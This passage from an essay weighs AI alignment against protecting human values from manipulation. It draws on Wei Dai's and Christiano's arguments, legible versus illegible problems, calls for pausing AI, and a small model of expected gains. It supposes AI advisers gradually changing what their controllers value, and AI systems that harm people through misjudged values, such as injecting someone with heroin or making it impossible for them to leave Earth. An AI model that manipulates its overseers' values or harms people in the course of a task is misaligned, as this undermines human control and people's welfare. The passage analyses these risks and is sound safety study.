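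This is also why protecting values might have to come first. Suppose a company spends ten years building an AI that reliably does what its directors want. During those years, the directors take daily advice from earlier models, which gradually change what they care about. The new system then carries out the altered wishes. In the 2018 debate, one participant distinguished the people who live in a world run by AI from the people who control the AI. It might be fine for the first group's values to change, but if the second group's values change, nobody with the original values is left in charge to judge whether the change was good.

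How much the order matters depends on whether early damage can be repaired. Dai imagined that if researchers solved metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true, they could build an AI that could identify its user's real values and later undo any corruption of them. Without that, people might ask their AIs to make their views permanent. He expected some groups to reward members for doing this as a display of loyalty, which would lead others to copy them to keep their standing. The researcher who gave the hundredfold estimate doubted this would happen, because the views that win status keep changing, so people who want status do better by staying flexible. Dai answered that most people don't think that far ahead.

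Dai has since argued that progress on alignment could make the problem of protecting human values worse. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he calls a problem legible if company leaders and governments understand it well enough to hold back an AI until the problem looks solved. An illegible problem is one they are likely to overlook. Suppose leaders are waiting only for alignment, which will take ten years, while protecting people's values will take fifteen. The public would then use AI without that protection for five years. If a researcher's work gets alignment solved two years sooner, that period grows to seven years.

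The example assumes that leaders would wait. If companies are going to release their systems on the same date regardless, faster work on alignment makes the release safer without any loss of time. Dai also gives what he takes to be Christiano's reply, that researchers sometimes have to solve a legible problem before they can reach a less legible one. One commenter distrusted any argument that people should avoid good work because others might respond badly to it. The commenter also thought some work on legible problems made the illegible ones worse, and gave RLHF as the main example.

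By Dai's reasoning, the charity's researcher might do the most good by making the problem of value manipulation obvious to the people who decide when to release AI. Dai considers this almost as useful as solving the problem. His *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists both intended and unintended manipulation. He admits there that he feels somewhat hopeless about explaining all the problems on the list, and suggests that it may matter more to convince leaders that there are serious problems neither they nor their advisers can see.

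Dai would not just have the charity hire more people, though. In late 2025 he warned that a movement to solve problems like manipulation could backfire if it didn't say early on that the problems might take too long to solve without a pause in AI development. Its members' careers and standing would come to depend on having promising solutions, which would make them slower to support a pause. In later comments, he argued for pausing now, partly to gain time for work on metaphilosophy and on AI's ability to do philosophy. Several readers of his earlier warning were unpersuaded. One thought decades might not be enough either, since people have worked on some of these problems for centuries. Another expected no pause longer than a "speed bump".

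### What would reverse the ranking

The two problems also affect each other's importance. Let *a* be the share of the future's value that misalignment would destroy, and *c* the share of the rest that people would lose because their values had gone wrong. The share that survives is (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*). Solving alignment alone adds *a*(1 − *c*), and solving the values problem alone adds *c*(1 − *a*). In the table, *a* stays at 20% and *c* varies.

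| Value of *c* | Where it comes from | Gain from solving alignment | Gain from protecting values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Dai's first reading of Christiano | 19.6 points | 1.6 points |
| 20% | Christiano's later figures | 16 points | 16 points |
| 50% | The low end of Dai's view | 10 points | 40 points |

An aligned AI benefits people less the more they would lose through bad values. So Dai said in 2018 that if the values problem was very hard, researchers should spend less effort on AI motivation and more on persuading governments to slow AI down.

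These gains assume complete solutions, and partial ones can change the order again. With *c* at 50%, suppose research could prevent half the loss from misalignment but only a tenth of the loss from bad values. The gains would then be 5 points for alignment and 4 for values, putting alignment slightly ahead. Dai's pessimism is therefore a reason both for and against funding work on values. If a defence needs decades of philosophy, delay is very harmful, but one more researcher is also unlikely to finish in time. A charity that expects simpler protections, such as waiting periods and wardens, to work has a better reason to hire her.

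The case for waiting for AI's help depends on whether AI becomes good at philosophy as quickly as it becomes good at persuasion. Forethought asked Dai in a 2026 interview whether the wisdom of leading systems would inevitably lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. If it does, help will arrive after the danger. Christiano took this possibility seriously in 2018 and thought one of the most promising responses was to make AI relatively better at philosophical questions, for example by breaking them into small parts or having systems debate each other. This work would address both problems at once.

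Teaching AI more facts about what people value is less urgent under most of these assumptions. The researcher who gave the hundredfold estimate described two failures caused by not knowing human values. In one, an AI injects someone with heroin because it predicts that the person will then want more. In the other, it guesses that a person would rather stay on Earth than explore space, and makes it impossible for them ever to leave. Today's chatbots could probably explain what is wrong with both. Better knowledge would matter more if future systems were sincerely trying to help but still made mistakes like these in unforeseen situations.

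Knowing their own values can help people resist manipulation. Dai gave the example of someone who threatens to torture a huge number of simulated people unless he hands over his resources. If he knew that happiness could outweigh suffering, he could refuse and use those resources to create enough happy people to make up for the suffering. Because he isn't sure, he is vulnerable to the threat. The other researcher agreed that this was a fair point and that alignment in the narrow sense would not provide this protection.
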